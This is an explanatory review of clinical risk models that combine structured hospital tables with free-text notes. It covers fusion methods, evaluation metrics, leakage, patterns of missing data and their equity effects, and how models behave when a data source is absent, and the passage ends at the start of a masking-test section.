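# Clinical risk models that combine tables and free-text notes: reliability across patient groups and when a data source is missing

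## How a risk model combines tables and clinical notes

A clinical risk model is a program that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death before discharge or a return to hospital within 30 days. Hospitals keep these records in two main forms. Structured data are table entries for vital signs, laboratory results, diagnosis codes, medications, age and sex. Clinical notes are free text that doctors, nurses and radiologists write.

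Older risk scores use tables alone. *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data* (Falcone, Forestiero and colleagues, 2026) describes scores including SAPS II, which adds up weighted points for 17 variables from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and converts the sum into a probability of death. Many newer models combine tables with notes, and some add images such as chest X-rays. Each kind of input is a data source, or modality, and fusion is the step that combines them into one prediction.

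A risk model that combines tables and clinical notes can score well on average and still miss a larger share of at-risk patients in one group than in another. These groups may be defined by age, race or language, for example. The model can also fail when a data source it was trained on is unavailable during patient care.

### The record of one hospital stay

*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) charts one patient's stay at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patient entered an intensive care unit (ICU) after a cardiac arrest, moved to a general ward, had surgery, returned to the ICU as planned, and eventually went home. The tables cover the stay unevenly. They contain frequent vital signs only for the days in the ICU, but laboratory results for the whole stay. Temperature readings cluster at the start because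 staff were managing the patient's temperature as a treatment.

Besides measurements, the tables record drugs and diagnoses. One table lists the drugs that doctors ordered, and another lists the drugs that staff gave, based on barcode scans of the patient's wristband and the medication. Diagnosis codes are added last, when trained coders review the signed notes and assign up to 39 codes for billing. A bedside measurement has two timestamps, one for when it applies and one for when staff validated it.

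Clinical notes contain information that tables have no field for. Boie, Giesa and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal data for predictive medicine*, give the example of a doctor who writes that a patient's low blood pressure is probably due to septic shock. The tables would contain the pressure reading and perhaps a drug dose, but not the reasoning that connects them. Notes are also messier than tables, with local abbreviations, typing errors, jargon, and laboratory values typed into the middle of sentences. *Multi-Modal Fusion of Routine Care Electronic Health Records (EHR)* points out that the two sources overlap, because staff derive many of the structured codes from the notes. Adding a second source helps a model only to the extent that it contains information the first lacks.

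### Fixing the prediction time and the outcome

Before training a model, developers decide how much of the hospital stay it can use, when it makes its prediction, and how to define the outcome. El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Clinical Text Enough?*, studied 2,254 heart-failure stays at a Paris hospital. At discharge, their models predict death within three months, which occurred in about 11% of patients. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?*, use tables and chest X-rays instead of notes. They predict death before discharge from the first 48 hours in the ICU, so they exclude ICU stays shorter than 48 hours.

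*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares language models with conventional models, counts death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission.

A risk model should use only inputs that are available at the time of prediction. At hour 48, for example, neither the billing codes nor the discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of the stay, exists yet. A model that uses the discharge summary to predict death in hospital has a form of leakage, because the text was written after the outcome. Zhu and colleagues call this kind of task retrospective because it classifies a finished record, and they reserve "prospective" for predicting events still to come.

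### Turning tables and notes into numbers

Measurements arrive at irregular times, so developers usually place them on a regular grid. Yin and colleagues use one row per hour. If an hour has no reading, they carry the last one forward, or insert the median if there is no earlier reading. They also add a mask column for each measurement, with a 1 where staff took a reading and a 0 where they did not, because the absence of a test can be informative.

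Tree-based models and transformers then dominate. Tree-based models such as XGBoost and CatBoost build many small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. They need one fixed-length row per patient, so developers first reduce a series of heart rates to its mean, range or last value. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* compared methods on eight hospital datasets and found CatBoost and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tables, in the top tier. Transformers take the sequence itself. Their central operation, attention, weights each element by its relevance to the others, which preserves changes over time that a mean would hide.

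A language model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The widely used BERT-type models accept only a limited length of text. Hooman, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, join a patient's notes in time order, cut them into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), pass each chunk through a model called BioClinicalBERT, and average the resulting embeddings. Averaging gives every patient a list of the same length, but a single important sentence has little effect on the average when the notes are long. El Khettari and colleagues try to keep such detail by locating 23 types of medical term in the text, such as pathologies and treatments, and giving each type its own embedding.

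Missing values and missing sources need different handling. A missing value is a single empty field, such as a potassium level that nobody measured that morning. The developer can estimate it from earlier readings or from other patients. A source is missing when a patient lacks a whole kind of input, such as having no notes at all, so there is no earlier reading of that kind to carry forward. Of the 26,947 ICU stays that Yin and colleagues selected, only 7,149 (27%) had a chest X-ray between 24 hours before ICU admission and 48 hours after it.

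The availability pattern, δ, shows which sources a patient has. If the sources are listed in the order tables, notes, X-ray, then δ = (1, 1, 0) describes a patient who has tables and notes but no X-ray. A complete-case cohort includes only patients who have every source. In the study by Yin and colleagues, this cohort contains 7,149 patients.

### Early, joint and late fusion

Write *s* for the table features, *t* for the note text and *p* for the predicted risk. The three standard designs differ in where the two inputs meet:

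- **Early fusion:** *p* = *f*([*s*, *e*(*t*)]), where *e* turns the text into numbers and the brackets mean "placed side by side".
- **Joint fusion:** *p* = *g*(*h*₁(*s*), *h*₂(*t*)), where the encoders *h*₁ and *h*₂ can train together with *g*.
- **Late fusion:** *p* = *w*·*f*₁(*s*) + (1 − *w*)·*f*₂(*t*), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are separate models and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1.

Early fusion turns the notes into extra columns of the table. Falcone and colleagues cluster similar notes using their embeddings, add the cluster's label to each patient's row, and train a random forest, which is many decision trees that vote. Boie and colleagues recommend early fusion for smaller datasets and single-hospital studies because it needs less data and computing power. However, compressing a note into a few columns can discard important information.

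In joint fusion, which Boie and colleagues call intermediate fusion, each source first passes through its own encoder, and the model learns how to relate the encoders' outputs. One method is a gate, a set of learned weights between 0 and 1 that scales one representation for each patient before the model adds it to another. Another is cross-attention. In the version that Hooman and colleagues use, the model gives each chunk of the notes a weight for each hour of the table, then updates the chunk with the weighted average of those hours. They treat updating the table from the notes as a separate pathway. Joint fusion can pick up combinations that neither source reveals alone, but it needs the most data and the most careful design. Developers do not always train every part of the model. El Khettari and colleagues, for example, kept their language model fixed and trained only the layers above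 it.

Late fusion trains one model per source and merges their outputs, either by averaging or by stacking, in which a small additional model learns how much weight to give each. Developers can replace one model without changing the others, and the system can still estimate risk when one source is missing. However, late fusion cannot learn interactions between individual findings in different sources, because it combines the sources only after each model has reduced its own input to a risk. A borderline laboratory value and an ambiguous remark by a nurse, for example, may each mean little alone but a good deal together.

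### Giving both sources to a language model as text

A newer approach uses a single large language model (LLM) instead of separate encoders. The developer writes the table out as text and gives it to the LLM together with the notes. In *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a template that begins with the patient's age and sex, lists medications and laboratory results, and continues with sections of the discharge note. They leave the LLM unchanged, average its internal numerical states over the whole input, and train a linear classifier on that average.

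The classifier sorted 13,645 Boston admissions into seven diagnosis categories. Its accuracy was 91.8% with both notes and tables, 91.3% with notes alone and 89.3% with tables alone, under a scoring rule that also gave credit for some closely related diagnoses. Adding tables to the notes therefore raised accuracy by only half a percentage point. The task was easier than forecasting because the model categorized stays that had already ended. Liu and colleagues describe it as help with coding at discharge.

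Another version skips the classifier and uses the LLM's output as the prediction. El Khettari and colleagues gave three models the French records and prompted them to predict whether each patient would die within three months. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, output 1 for every patient when it was given both the table and the notes and restricted to outputting 0 or 1. Rewriting the table as sentences did not fix this. The models had only 4 to 7 billion parameters, a size chosen to suit hospital computers, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

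*Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025) uses both the older and newer approaches. An LLM first extracts the facts relevant to the task from the notes, with support from retrieved medical literature. A second stage then combines those facts with features from the tables.

### Measuring the predictions

Consider 100 invented patients, 10 of whom die. A model has assigned each of them one of three risks.

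| Predicted risk | Patients | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20% | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| 5% | 60 | 1 | 59 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Suppose the hospital flags every patient with a predicted risk above 50%. **Sensitivity**, or the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the hospital flags, here 60% (6 of 10). The **false positive rate** is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags, here 4% (4 of 90). Lowering the cut-off to 10% raises sensitivity to 90% (9 of 10) but also raises the false positive rate to 34% (31 of 90).

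**AUROC** summarizes this trade-off over all cut-offs as the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counted as half. Counted this way, the model ranks 775 of the 900 possible pairs here correctly, so its AUROC is 0.86, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

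**AUPRC** replaces the false positive rate with precision, the share of flagged patients who do have the outcome. Precision is 60% at the higher cut-off, 22.5% at the lower one and 10% if the hospital flags everyone. Weighting each precision by the sensitivity gained at that step gives an AUPRC of 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.225 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.44, compared with 0.10 for random guessing. AUPRC depends heavily on how rare the outcome is. With ten times as many survivors in each row, AUROC would stay at 0.86, but precision in the top group would drop from 60% to 13%.

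Both measures concern ranking. **Calibration** is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and here it is poor: the predictions add up to 16 deaths, and 10 occurred. **Expected calibration error** (ECE) takes the gap between predicted and observed risk in each group and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = 0.10 × |0.70 − 0.60| + 0.30 × |0.20 − 0.10| + 0.60 × |0.05 − 0.017| = 0.06

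*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* proposes accepting models of chronic disease risk only if their ECE is below 0.03. This model would not meet that condition. But a model can have a low ECE and still fail to distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. For example, if 10 of 100 patients developed the disease, a model that gave all 100 a risk of 10% would have an ECE of zero.

The **Brier score** reflects both qualities. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted risk and *y* is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for a survivor. Lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.066, compared with 0.09 for the model that gives every patient a 10% risk.

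In the French heart-failure study, the best AUROC was 0.76 from notes alone, 0.79 from tables alone and 0.84 from late fusion with stacking. But AUROC alone can be misleading. Late fusion by simple averaging had an AUROC of 0.80, about the same as the tables-only model, yet at the cut-offs in use it flagged 9% of the patients who died, compared with 69% for the tables-only model.

Adding a second data source does not always improve predictions. When Zhu and colleagues gave OpenAI's LLM GPT-5 both tables and notes in one prompt, its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.92, compared with 0.81 from tables alone and 0.98 from notes alone. The notes were discharge summaries, which inflates the notes-only result even though the researchers deleted explicit words such as "deceased". Only 17 of the 200 test patients died. A fusion model trained for the task reached 0.96, slightly above the 0.94 of the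 best tables-only model.

### The Boston dataset behind much of the evidence

Liu, Zhu, Hooman, Yin, Falcone and their colleagues all use MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess. The current version covers 364,627 people, 546,028 hospitalizations and 94,458 ICU stays between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Many studies use the earlier version 2.2, which has 73,181 ICU stays. Its ICU patients were 65 years old on average, 44% were women, and 11.6% died in hospital.

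The notes come in a linked collection, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which holds 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports. It has no nursing notes or daily progress notes, so researchers who want a doctor's impressions from the first day need another source. Zhu and colleagues used the older MIMIC-III. De-identification also removed the Social History section of the discharge summaries, and with it much of what doctors had written about patients' circumstances.

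A second linked collection holds 377,110 chest X-ray images. According to the MIMIC documentation, these cover only 64,588 people who came to the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, and Johnson and colleagues warn that linking the collections can therefore bias the sample. Two other details matter when comparing patient groups: releases before version 3.0 marked a primary language other than English only with a question mark, and all patients older than 89 share a single recorded age.

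All of these records come from one hospital, with its own patients, software and habits of ordering tests and writing notes. El Khettari and colleagues, who also used data from a single hospital, caution that death rates, documentation and the distribution of measurements may differ elsewhere. The same caution applies to the Boston data. Even when several MIMIC-IV papers agree, their evidence comes from one hospital. Public data offer limited ways to check whether the results hold elsewhere. The eICU database covers 208 US hospitals, but Johnson and colleagues observe that most public intensive care datasets contain clinical observations and omit free text.

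## Why a data source is missing, and for which patients

Most patients in the Boston data lack at least one source. *MoE-Health* (Wang and Yang, 2025) found tables, notes and chest X-rays together in 37.4% of 31,088 MIMIC-IV admissions. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025) found no eligible discharge summary for 35.15% of 20,000 patients. In the ICU cohort of Yin and colleagues, 73.5% of stays lacked a paired chest X-ray.

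Each figure depends on the study's selection rules as well as on the hospital. Liang and colleagues included adults who were discharged alive from their first recorded admission, and accepted summaries dated up to 24 hours after discharge. Yin and colleagues removed stays without a discharge note before looking for X-rays, although their models use no notes. Their figure of 73.5% therefore describes patients whose records were already more complete than average.

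### Why a source is absent

A model can use a note only after its author finalizes it, which can be hours after the events it describes. If a doctor examines a patient at nine in the morning and signs the note that evening, a model that runs at noon can't include it. *MultiCardioNet* (Jandoubi and Akhloufi, 2026) applies this rule to radiology reports. The model predicts, 24 hours after a patient enters the ICU, whether the patient will die or start vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in the following 48 hours. It uses only reports that the radiologist had finalized by hour 24. Of the 10,911 stays in the test set, 6,675 (61%) had no such report. Some of these patients may have had a scan whose report came too late, and others no scan at all.

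Liang and colleagues were more lenient and allowed a day for late paperwork, which is why they describe their inputs as retrospective. A hospital that ran their model at the moment of discharge would probably lack summaries for more than 35.15% of patients.

In other cases there is no report because no clinician ordered the test. Clinicians order a chest X-ray when they think a patient might need one, so patients who get X-rays differ from those who don't even before the X-ray is taken.

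Data may also be missing because a patient is new to the hospital or usually goes elsewhere. Models often use earlier diagnoses, prescriptions and notes, and the hospital has few or none for these patients. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (2025) reports that, of the roughly 4 million patients in the database of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, only 41% had a recorded diagnosis, 33% had a recorded medication, and 18% had records spanning at least six years.

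Hospitals differ in what data they store and how they store it. Wang and Yang point to data collection protocols, technical infrastructure and the quality of documentation. Jandoubi and Akhloufi found such differences when they tested their model on the eICU database. It had no comparable radiology text, and its tables supplied 68 structured features, while the full model uses 256, so they tested a version without radiology reports. Liang and colleagues also used eICU. They sorted its table columns into ten groups, such as laboratory values and vital signs, and counted a group as missing when more than 80% of its fields were empty. Their eICU results on missing sources therefore apply only to gaps in tables, not to missing notes.

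Sometimes staff record data that software later loses. In the MIMIC-IV extract that Liang and colleagues used, magnesium and phosphate results are absent, and a filter on the temperature range removed readings taken in Fahrenheit. These errors affected individual fields, but similar ones can remove a whole source. For example, if a hospital renames a type of note, a query for the old name returns nothing.

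In research data, unlike in clinical care, a source can also be missing because the public release does not cover it. Of the 12,793 patients in the Liang cohort who had a radiology report, only 1,362 also had a chest X-ray image. The image collection is limited to emergency department patients from 2011 to 2016, so many of the others may have had an X-ray that it omits. A model trained on these data can learn to treat a missing image as a sign of a particular period or route into the hospital, an association that would not apply at a hospital using the model today.

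### Why discharge summaries leak the outcome

Discharge summaries cause the opposite problem because research data can include them at a point when, at the bedside, they would not yet have been written. This leakage can occur when developers match notes to patients by admission number without checking dates. For a patient who dies on day nine, the input for a prediction at hour 48 then includes an account of the treatments that failed and the decision to stop them.

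The model learns to recognize descriptions of dying in patient summaries. It scores well on the test set because the test patients have the same kind of summary. On a real ward, however, these summaries, its most useful input, are never available when it makes a prediction.

Jandoubi and Akhloufi left discharge summaries out for this reason. Wang and Yang list them among the notes their model uses, but describe their readmission task as using notes from the first 48 hours after admission. If a patient stays longer than two days, the discharge summary comes after that window, so a prediction from the notes is a forecast only if a date filter removed the summary.

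Using a discharge summary to predict readmission is easier to justify, because the doctor normally writes it before the outcome. But the Liang study allows a day after discharge, so a summary finished at hour 20 could postdate a readmission at hour 10, though such cases are probably rare.

The rule for selecting notes can also leak the outcome. Jandoubi and Akhloufi required every report to fall within the first 24 hours and, for patients who deteriorated, also to precede the first event. At the bedside, nobody knows yet whether the second condition applies. It should make no difference in this study, because the researchers excluded every stay with an event in the first 24 hours. Without that exclusion, it would shorten the window only for patients who deteriorated early, and a missing report would then be a clue to the outcome.

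### Missing completely at random, at random and not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of being missing depends on. As before, δ is the availability pattern. Here *x*₁ is the data the hospital has on a patient, and *x*₂ is what the absent source would have contained.

- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** P(δ | *x*₁, *x*₂) = P(δ). Availability has nothing to do with the patient's data.
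- **Missing at random (MAR):** P(δ | *x*₁, *x*₂) = P(δ | *x*₁). Availability may depend on the patient's data, but only on the part that the hospital has.
- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** P(δ | *x*₁, *x*₂) still depends on *x*₂. Even among patients with identical recorded data, availability is related to what the absent source would have contained.

A server failure that destroys one night's notes across the whole hospital comes close to missing completely at random (MCAR), because it affects mild and severe cases alike. The patients who still have notes are a fair sample of all patients, so a complete-case cohort is smaller but not skewed. If the failure affects only the ICU, the complete-case cohort is skewed toward milder cases.

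The name "missing at random" is misleading, because missingness can follow a strong pattern as long as the recorded data explain it. Suppose doctors order chest X-rays based only on the oxygen saturation in the table. Patients with X-rays will then be sicker than patients without them. But once a developer accounts for saturation, the absence of an X-ray gives no further information about what the image would have shown.

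Data are missing not at random when the reason they are missing isn't recorded. For example, a doctor may order an X-ray because a patient looks gray and is breathing oddly, which no table field captures. Another patient may be unable to afford an appointment, so nobody writes the note that would have described the symptoms.

The data alone cannot show whether a source is missing at random or not at random, because checking would require the contents of the missing source. Liang and colleagues treat the missingness in MIMIC-IV as not at random, and support this by showing that outcomes differ depending on which sources are available. These differences are strong evidence against data being missing completely at random. But they would also appear if data were missing at random and recorded signs of illness explained both whether a patient had an X-ray and whether they were later readmitted.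 The assumption is reasonable because clinicians very likely act on things they never record, but it rests more on knowledge of clinical practice than on the outcome rates.

### What the availability pattern predicts

Informative missingness is broader than MNAR. It includes any case where the absence of data indicates something about a patient's condition or care, even if the recorded data also indicate it. In the cohort of Liang and colleagues, 20.7% of patients with all four sources (tables, discharge summary, radiology report and X-ray image) returned to the hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of all other patients. Within 90 days of discharge, 7.1% of patients with all four sources entered an ICU, compared with 3.2% of the others.

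| Available sources | Patients | Readmission within 30 days | ICU within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables only | 4,734 | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| Tables and radiology report | 2,222 | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Tables and discharge summary | 2,468 | 12.7% | 2.6% |
| Tables, discharge summary and radiology report | 9,209 | 14.4% | 4.6% |
| All four | 1,293 | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The remaining 74 patients had an X-ray image but no discharge summary. Five of them also had no radiology report. All five returned within 30 days, but the group is too small for that rate to be useful for prediction.

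Serious illness can lead to both a complete record and readmission, so these figures do not show that a complete record causes readmission or that a missing source protects against it. Suppose that seriously ill patients have a 30% chance of readmission and other patients 10%, whatever their records contain. If 53.5% of the patients with all four sources are seriously ill, and 16.5% of everyone else, the readmission rates come out at exactly 20.7% and 13.3%. The limited coverage of the image collection could also explain the difference. The rates also do not rise steadily with the number of sources, since patients with tables and a radiology report were readmitted less often than patients with tables alone.

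Liang and colleagues assume that availability has some direct effect on outcomes, because ordering a test goes along with other decisions about care. This is plausible, since an X-ray that reveals pneumonia leads to antibiotics. But the patients received ordinary care, and nobody assigned tests at random. The study's "treatment effect" for each pattern of available data is the average prediction error on held-out patients with that pattern. This estimate can improve predictions, but it cannot show what would happen if doctors ordered more X-rays.

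Missing data can also be associated with higher risk. In Jandoubi and Akhloufi's test set, 48.6% of patients without an eligible radiology report deteriorated, compared with 16.2% of patients with one. The researchers suggest possible reasons including workflow, the use of imaging, the time filter and the mix of patients, but do not choose between them. A model whose only input was whether a report existed had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.90 for the full model. Another study using records from the same hospital found higher risk among patients with a complete set of sources, so the meaning of a missing source depends on the cohort, the outcome and the time filter.

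Informative missingness affects tables too. Jandoubi and Akhloufi shuffled each structured feature in turn to see how much their model's performance dropped. Only two of the eight most important features were clinical values, the lowest systolic blood pressure and the lowest heart rate. The other six were counts of how often staff had measured something, or markers that a standard deviation was missing.

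A model that uses such signals depends on local habits and can lose accuracy when a hospital changes its ordering rules. It can also reproduce unequal care. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* (2023), a University of Pennsylvania thesis, tested ways of handling missing data in a palliative care model at one site. Giving the model an indicator for missing values produced the largest racial disparities of the methods tested and would have directed more palliative care to white patients.

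### Whose records are thinner

In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) checked whether the conditions that 134,513 people reported in a survey also appeared in their hospital records. The participants were all in All of Us, a US research program that combines surveys with hospital records. More than half said they had struggled to afford care or had delayed it in the previous year.

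For 29 of 37 conditions that people reported having, the diagnosis was more often missing from the records of those with poor access to care. Among people who reported hypertension, it was missing for 47% of those with poor access and 41% of the others. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%. People with poor access were more often Black, Hispanic, female and young.

The differences between the groups are small compared with the overall rate of missing diagnoses. Even with good access, most people who reported depression had no diagnosis of it in their record. After adjusting for the condition, Zink and colleagues found that poor access lowered the chance of a recorded diagnosis by about one percentage point, or two if they used only the previous year of records, as many risk models do. They also treated patients' reports as correct, so a condition reported by mistake counts as a missing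 diagnosis, as does one recorded only at a clinic outside the program.

Researchers can widen such gaps by keeping only patients with full records. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* applied 19 common filters, such as requiring a recorded medication, one at a time to about 12 million patients in four databases. At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters affected Black patients significantly more than white patients. At Columbia University's medical center, American Indian and Alaska Native patients were the worst affected group for 18 filters. In All of Us, which recruits volunteers and aims for diversity, most groups followed a similar pattern. Even small differences are statistically significant in samples this large, so the Cedars-Sinai count shows how consistent the effect was but doesn't measure its size.

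This comparison leaves out patients with no recorded race, who made up 36% of patients in the Cedars-Sinai database and 60% in Columbia's. The filters removed more of these patients than of any other large group. They have probably had little contact with the hospital, so the racial gap is hardest to measure among the patients with the least data. None of the 19 filters required a clinical note, but limiting a cohort to patients with both tabular data and notes selects patients in much the same way.

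People who receive no care do not appear in clinical datasets. *A Conference (Missingness in Action) to Address Missingness in Data and AI* observes that even the largest of these datasets cover a small fraction of the population and represent communities that have had the best access to care.

Gaps also tend to occur together, a pattern that Getzen, Ungar and colleagues built into their 2023 study *Mining for Equitable Health*. A summary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example that a record usually contains both diabetes and insulin or neither. The same probably holds across sources, because a person who rarely sees a doctor has few codes and few notes. If so, tables would be a poor substitute for missing notes in the patients who most need a substitute.

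There is less evidence on language and insurance. Neither the filter study nor Zink and colleagues compared records by language, and the language field in older MIMIC-IV releases is too coarse for this comparison. Zink and colleagues say earlier studies used insurance mainly as an indirect measure of access, so they asked people directly about cost and delay.

### Research extracts and live data

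A patient's data may be complete in a research extract but missing when a model runs on the ward. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this difference at the University of Michigan in *Mind the Performance Gap*. Their model uses only tables to predict which inpatients will develop a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that often spreads in hospitals. They had trained it on the university's research data warehouse, which usually receives data between a day and a week after staff enter them. That was too slow for daily predictions, so they built a second pipeline with a delay of under eight hours. Staff may take up to eight hours, the length of a typical nursing shift, to enter non-urgent information.

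The pipelines also differed in content. Staff sometimes backdate vital signs. If a nurse enters a reading at 3 p.m. and dates it 11 a.m., the warehouse will place it at 11 a.m., but a model running at noon could not have used it. The warehouse identified inpatients from administrative codes, while the live system used the hospital's census.

The model had an AUROC of 0.778 on warehouse data from 2019–2020 and 0.767 on live data from July 2020 to June 2021, which covered 26,864 hospital stays. The confidence intervals overlap widely. The Brier score rose from 0.163 to 0.189, and its intervals do not overlap. The model therefore ranked patients about as well on the live data, but its probabilities seem to have been less accurate.

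Ötles and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the pipeline, although the COVID-19 pandemic also changed the patients and their care. Once the records had stopped changing, the team could extract the 2020–2021 data again from the warehouse. Comparing the two versions of that year's data isolates the effect of the pipeline, while comparing two years of warehouse data isolates changes in patients and care.

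Notes might widen this gap, because clinicians can take hours or days to finish and sign them. Recent models that combine tables and text still rely on retrospective data. Jandoubi and Akhloufi acknowledge that recorded timestamps cannot fully reproduce what was available in real time, and they call for a prospective test that uses only finalized reports. Filtering by timestamp is much better than not filtering, but a storage time shows when the hospital saved a report, which may be earlier than when a live feed would have delivered it to the model.

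## What a combined model does when a source is missing

A combined model is designed to take the same inputs for every patient. If a patient has no notes, the software must either supply a substitute or switch off the part of the model that processes notes. The predicted risk then depends on which option the developer chose and on whether the training data included patients without notes.

### What replaces the absent source

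The simplest way to fill in a missing source is with zeros. Developers usually standardize table values by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so a zero stands for an average measurement. A patient whose laboratory results never arrived therefore looks the same to the model as one whose results were all average. For notes, the zeros replace the embedding. Real notes do not produce all-zero embeddings, so a model trained only on complete records has not learned how to handle one. If the training data included patients without notes, the model can learn that the zeros mean notes are missing.

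Another option is to substitute the average embedding of all the training patients' notes. This keeps the input within a normal range, but the average doesn't describe any actual patient. Nothing in the input marks the notes as missing, either, unless the developer adds an indicator.

When a patient has no notes, some software passes an empty string to the language model. BERT-type models add markers to the start and end of every text, so they produce an embedding even when the text is empty. That embedding is neither zero nor the average embedding, and its effect on the risk estimate is hard to predict. If it resembles the embeddings of very short notes, for example, the model may estimate the patient's risk as if they had a short, uncomplicated stay. When an LLM reads the whole record as a prompt, the developer can leave out the notes section or write that no notes are available, and the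 two prompts can lead to different predictions.

A learned placeholder is a set of numbers adjusted during training, like the model's other weights. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring of Critical Care*, use placeholders for both tables and notes. If the tables are missing, a learned grid with one row for each of 48 hours draws on the patient's notes through cross-attention to produce a patient-specific stand-in for the tables. Other learned numbers encode whether each input is real or generated and which sources are available. When the model had only notes from MIMIC-III, these additions together raised AUPRC from 0.538 to 0.585. Placeholders need training examples with a source missing, so the researchers hid sources from some batches of patients during training.

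Models that use attention can skip a missing source. Attention weights add up to 1, so if a model normally gives tables 0.3, notes 0.5 and X-rays 0.2, masking the notes sets their weight to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. This adds no invented content, but the later layers receive a mixture that gives the tables twice their usual weight. Hooman and colleagues apply the same idea to ten pathways, each of which handles one source or a combination. Masking the notes switches off six pathways, including the one that combines all three sources, which has the most weight when the record is complete.

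### The best prediction for each availability pattern

Let *Y* be 1 if a patient has the outcome and 0 otherwise. The best possible prediction is

E[*Y* | observed sources, δ],

the average of *Y* among patients with the same observed data and the same availability pattern. Since *Y* is always 0 or 1, this average is the share of those patients who have the outcome. It is the best prediction in the sense that it gives the lowest expected Brier score. If a share *q* of a group has the outcome and the model gives everyone in the group a risk of *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the model, and it is zero when *p* = *q*.

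If tables are always available but notes and X-rays may be missing, there are four availability patterns, and each may need its own formula, even when sources are missing completely at random. A table value adds only what the notes leave out when they are present, but it also provides information about what they would have contained when they are missing.

Consider an invented model that combines a table score *s* and a note score *t*. Both are standardized, follow a normal distribution and are independent of each other:

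log-odds = −3 + 1.2*s* + 1.5*t*

The log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so the risk is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The hospital sends an alert when the risk exceeds 0.3. A patient with *s* = 1 and *t* = 1.6 has log-odds of 0.6 and a risk of 0.65, which triggers an alert. If the notes are missing and the software sets *t* to zero, the log-odds drop to −1.8 and the risk to 0.14, so there is no alert.

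The best prediction without notes averages the risk over all the notes that a patient with this table score might have had:

E[*Y* | *s*, no notes] = ∫ *p*(*s*, *t*) · P(*t* | *s*, no notes) d*t*

This formula assumes that the lack of notes does not itself affect the outcome. If notes are missing at random, the average for *s* = 1 is about 0.21, which is higher than 0.14 because worrying notes raise a low risk by more than reassuring notes reduce it. A note score of 1.5 would raise this patient's risk from 0.14 to 0.61, while a score of −1.5 would lower it only to 0.02.

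Zero-filling is therefore miscalibrated even when notes are missing at random. For a patient with an average table score (*s* = 0), it gives a risk of 5% when the correct risk is 10%. At high risks it overestimates instead, giving a patient with *s* = 3 a risk of 65% when the correct risk is 60%.

The correct average of 0.21 would not trigger an alert for the first patient either. Without the note, nothing distinguishes this patient from others with the same table score, and 79% of them will not have the outcome. But zero-filling also suppresses alerts that the tables alone would justify. A patient needs a table score of about 1.8 to reach the threshold with zero-filling, but only about 1.5 with the best prediction. About 3% of patients have scores between these values.

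The right answer also depends on why the notes are missing. The table below shows three possibilities for a patient with *s* = 1.

| Patients without notes | Average *t* their notes would have had | Best prediction | Zero-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as everyone else | 0 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Sicker than their tables suggest | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Healthier than their tables suggest | −0.5 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

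If patients without notes are sicker than their tables suggest, the hospital should send an alert for this patient. If they are healthier than their tables suggest, zero-filling happens to give nearly the right prediction. The best prediction also depends on how correlated the two sources are. If *s* and *t* had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 0.31 even with notes missing at random, because a high table score would make a worrying note more likely.

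A separate model trained on all patients' tables would learn the 0.21 directly, because 21% of patients with *s* = 1 have the outcome. Late fusion can fall back on such a model if the software drops the missing term and rescales the weights. If the software counts the missing risk as zero, equal weights would halve the prediction to 0.11. Even the correct fallback would give 0.21 in all three rows of the table, unless its training accounted for the availability pattern.

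### Hiding notes or tables at test time

Researchers measure these effects in real models with a masking test, which compares a trained model's predictions with and without a source. They hide the source regardless of the patient's condition, so the test imitates data missing completely at random and leaves out the effects of informative missingness.

Yang and colleagues tested their model on tables and notes from MIMIC-IV. The model uses 17 clinical variables and up to five notes from the first 48 hours in the ICU to predict death in hospital. Discharge summaries are written too late for this task, so the notes are presumably radiology reports.

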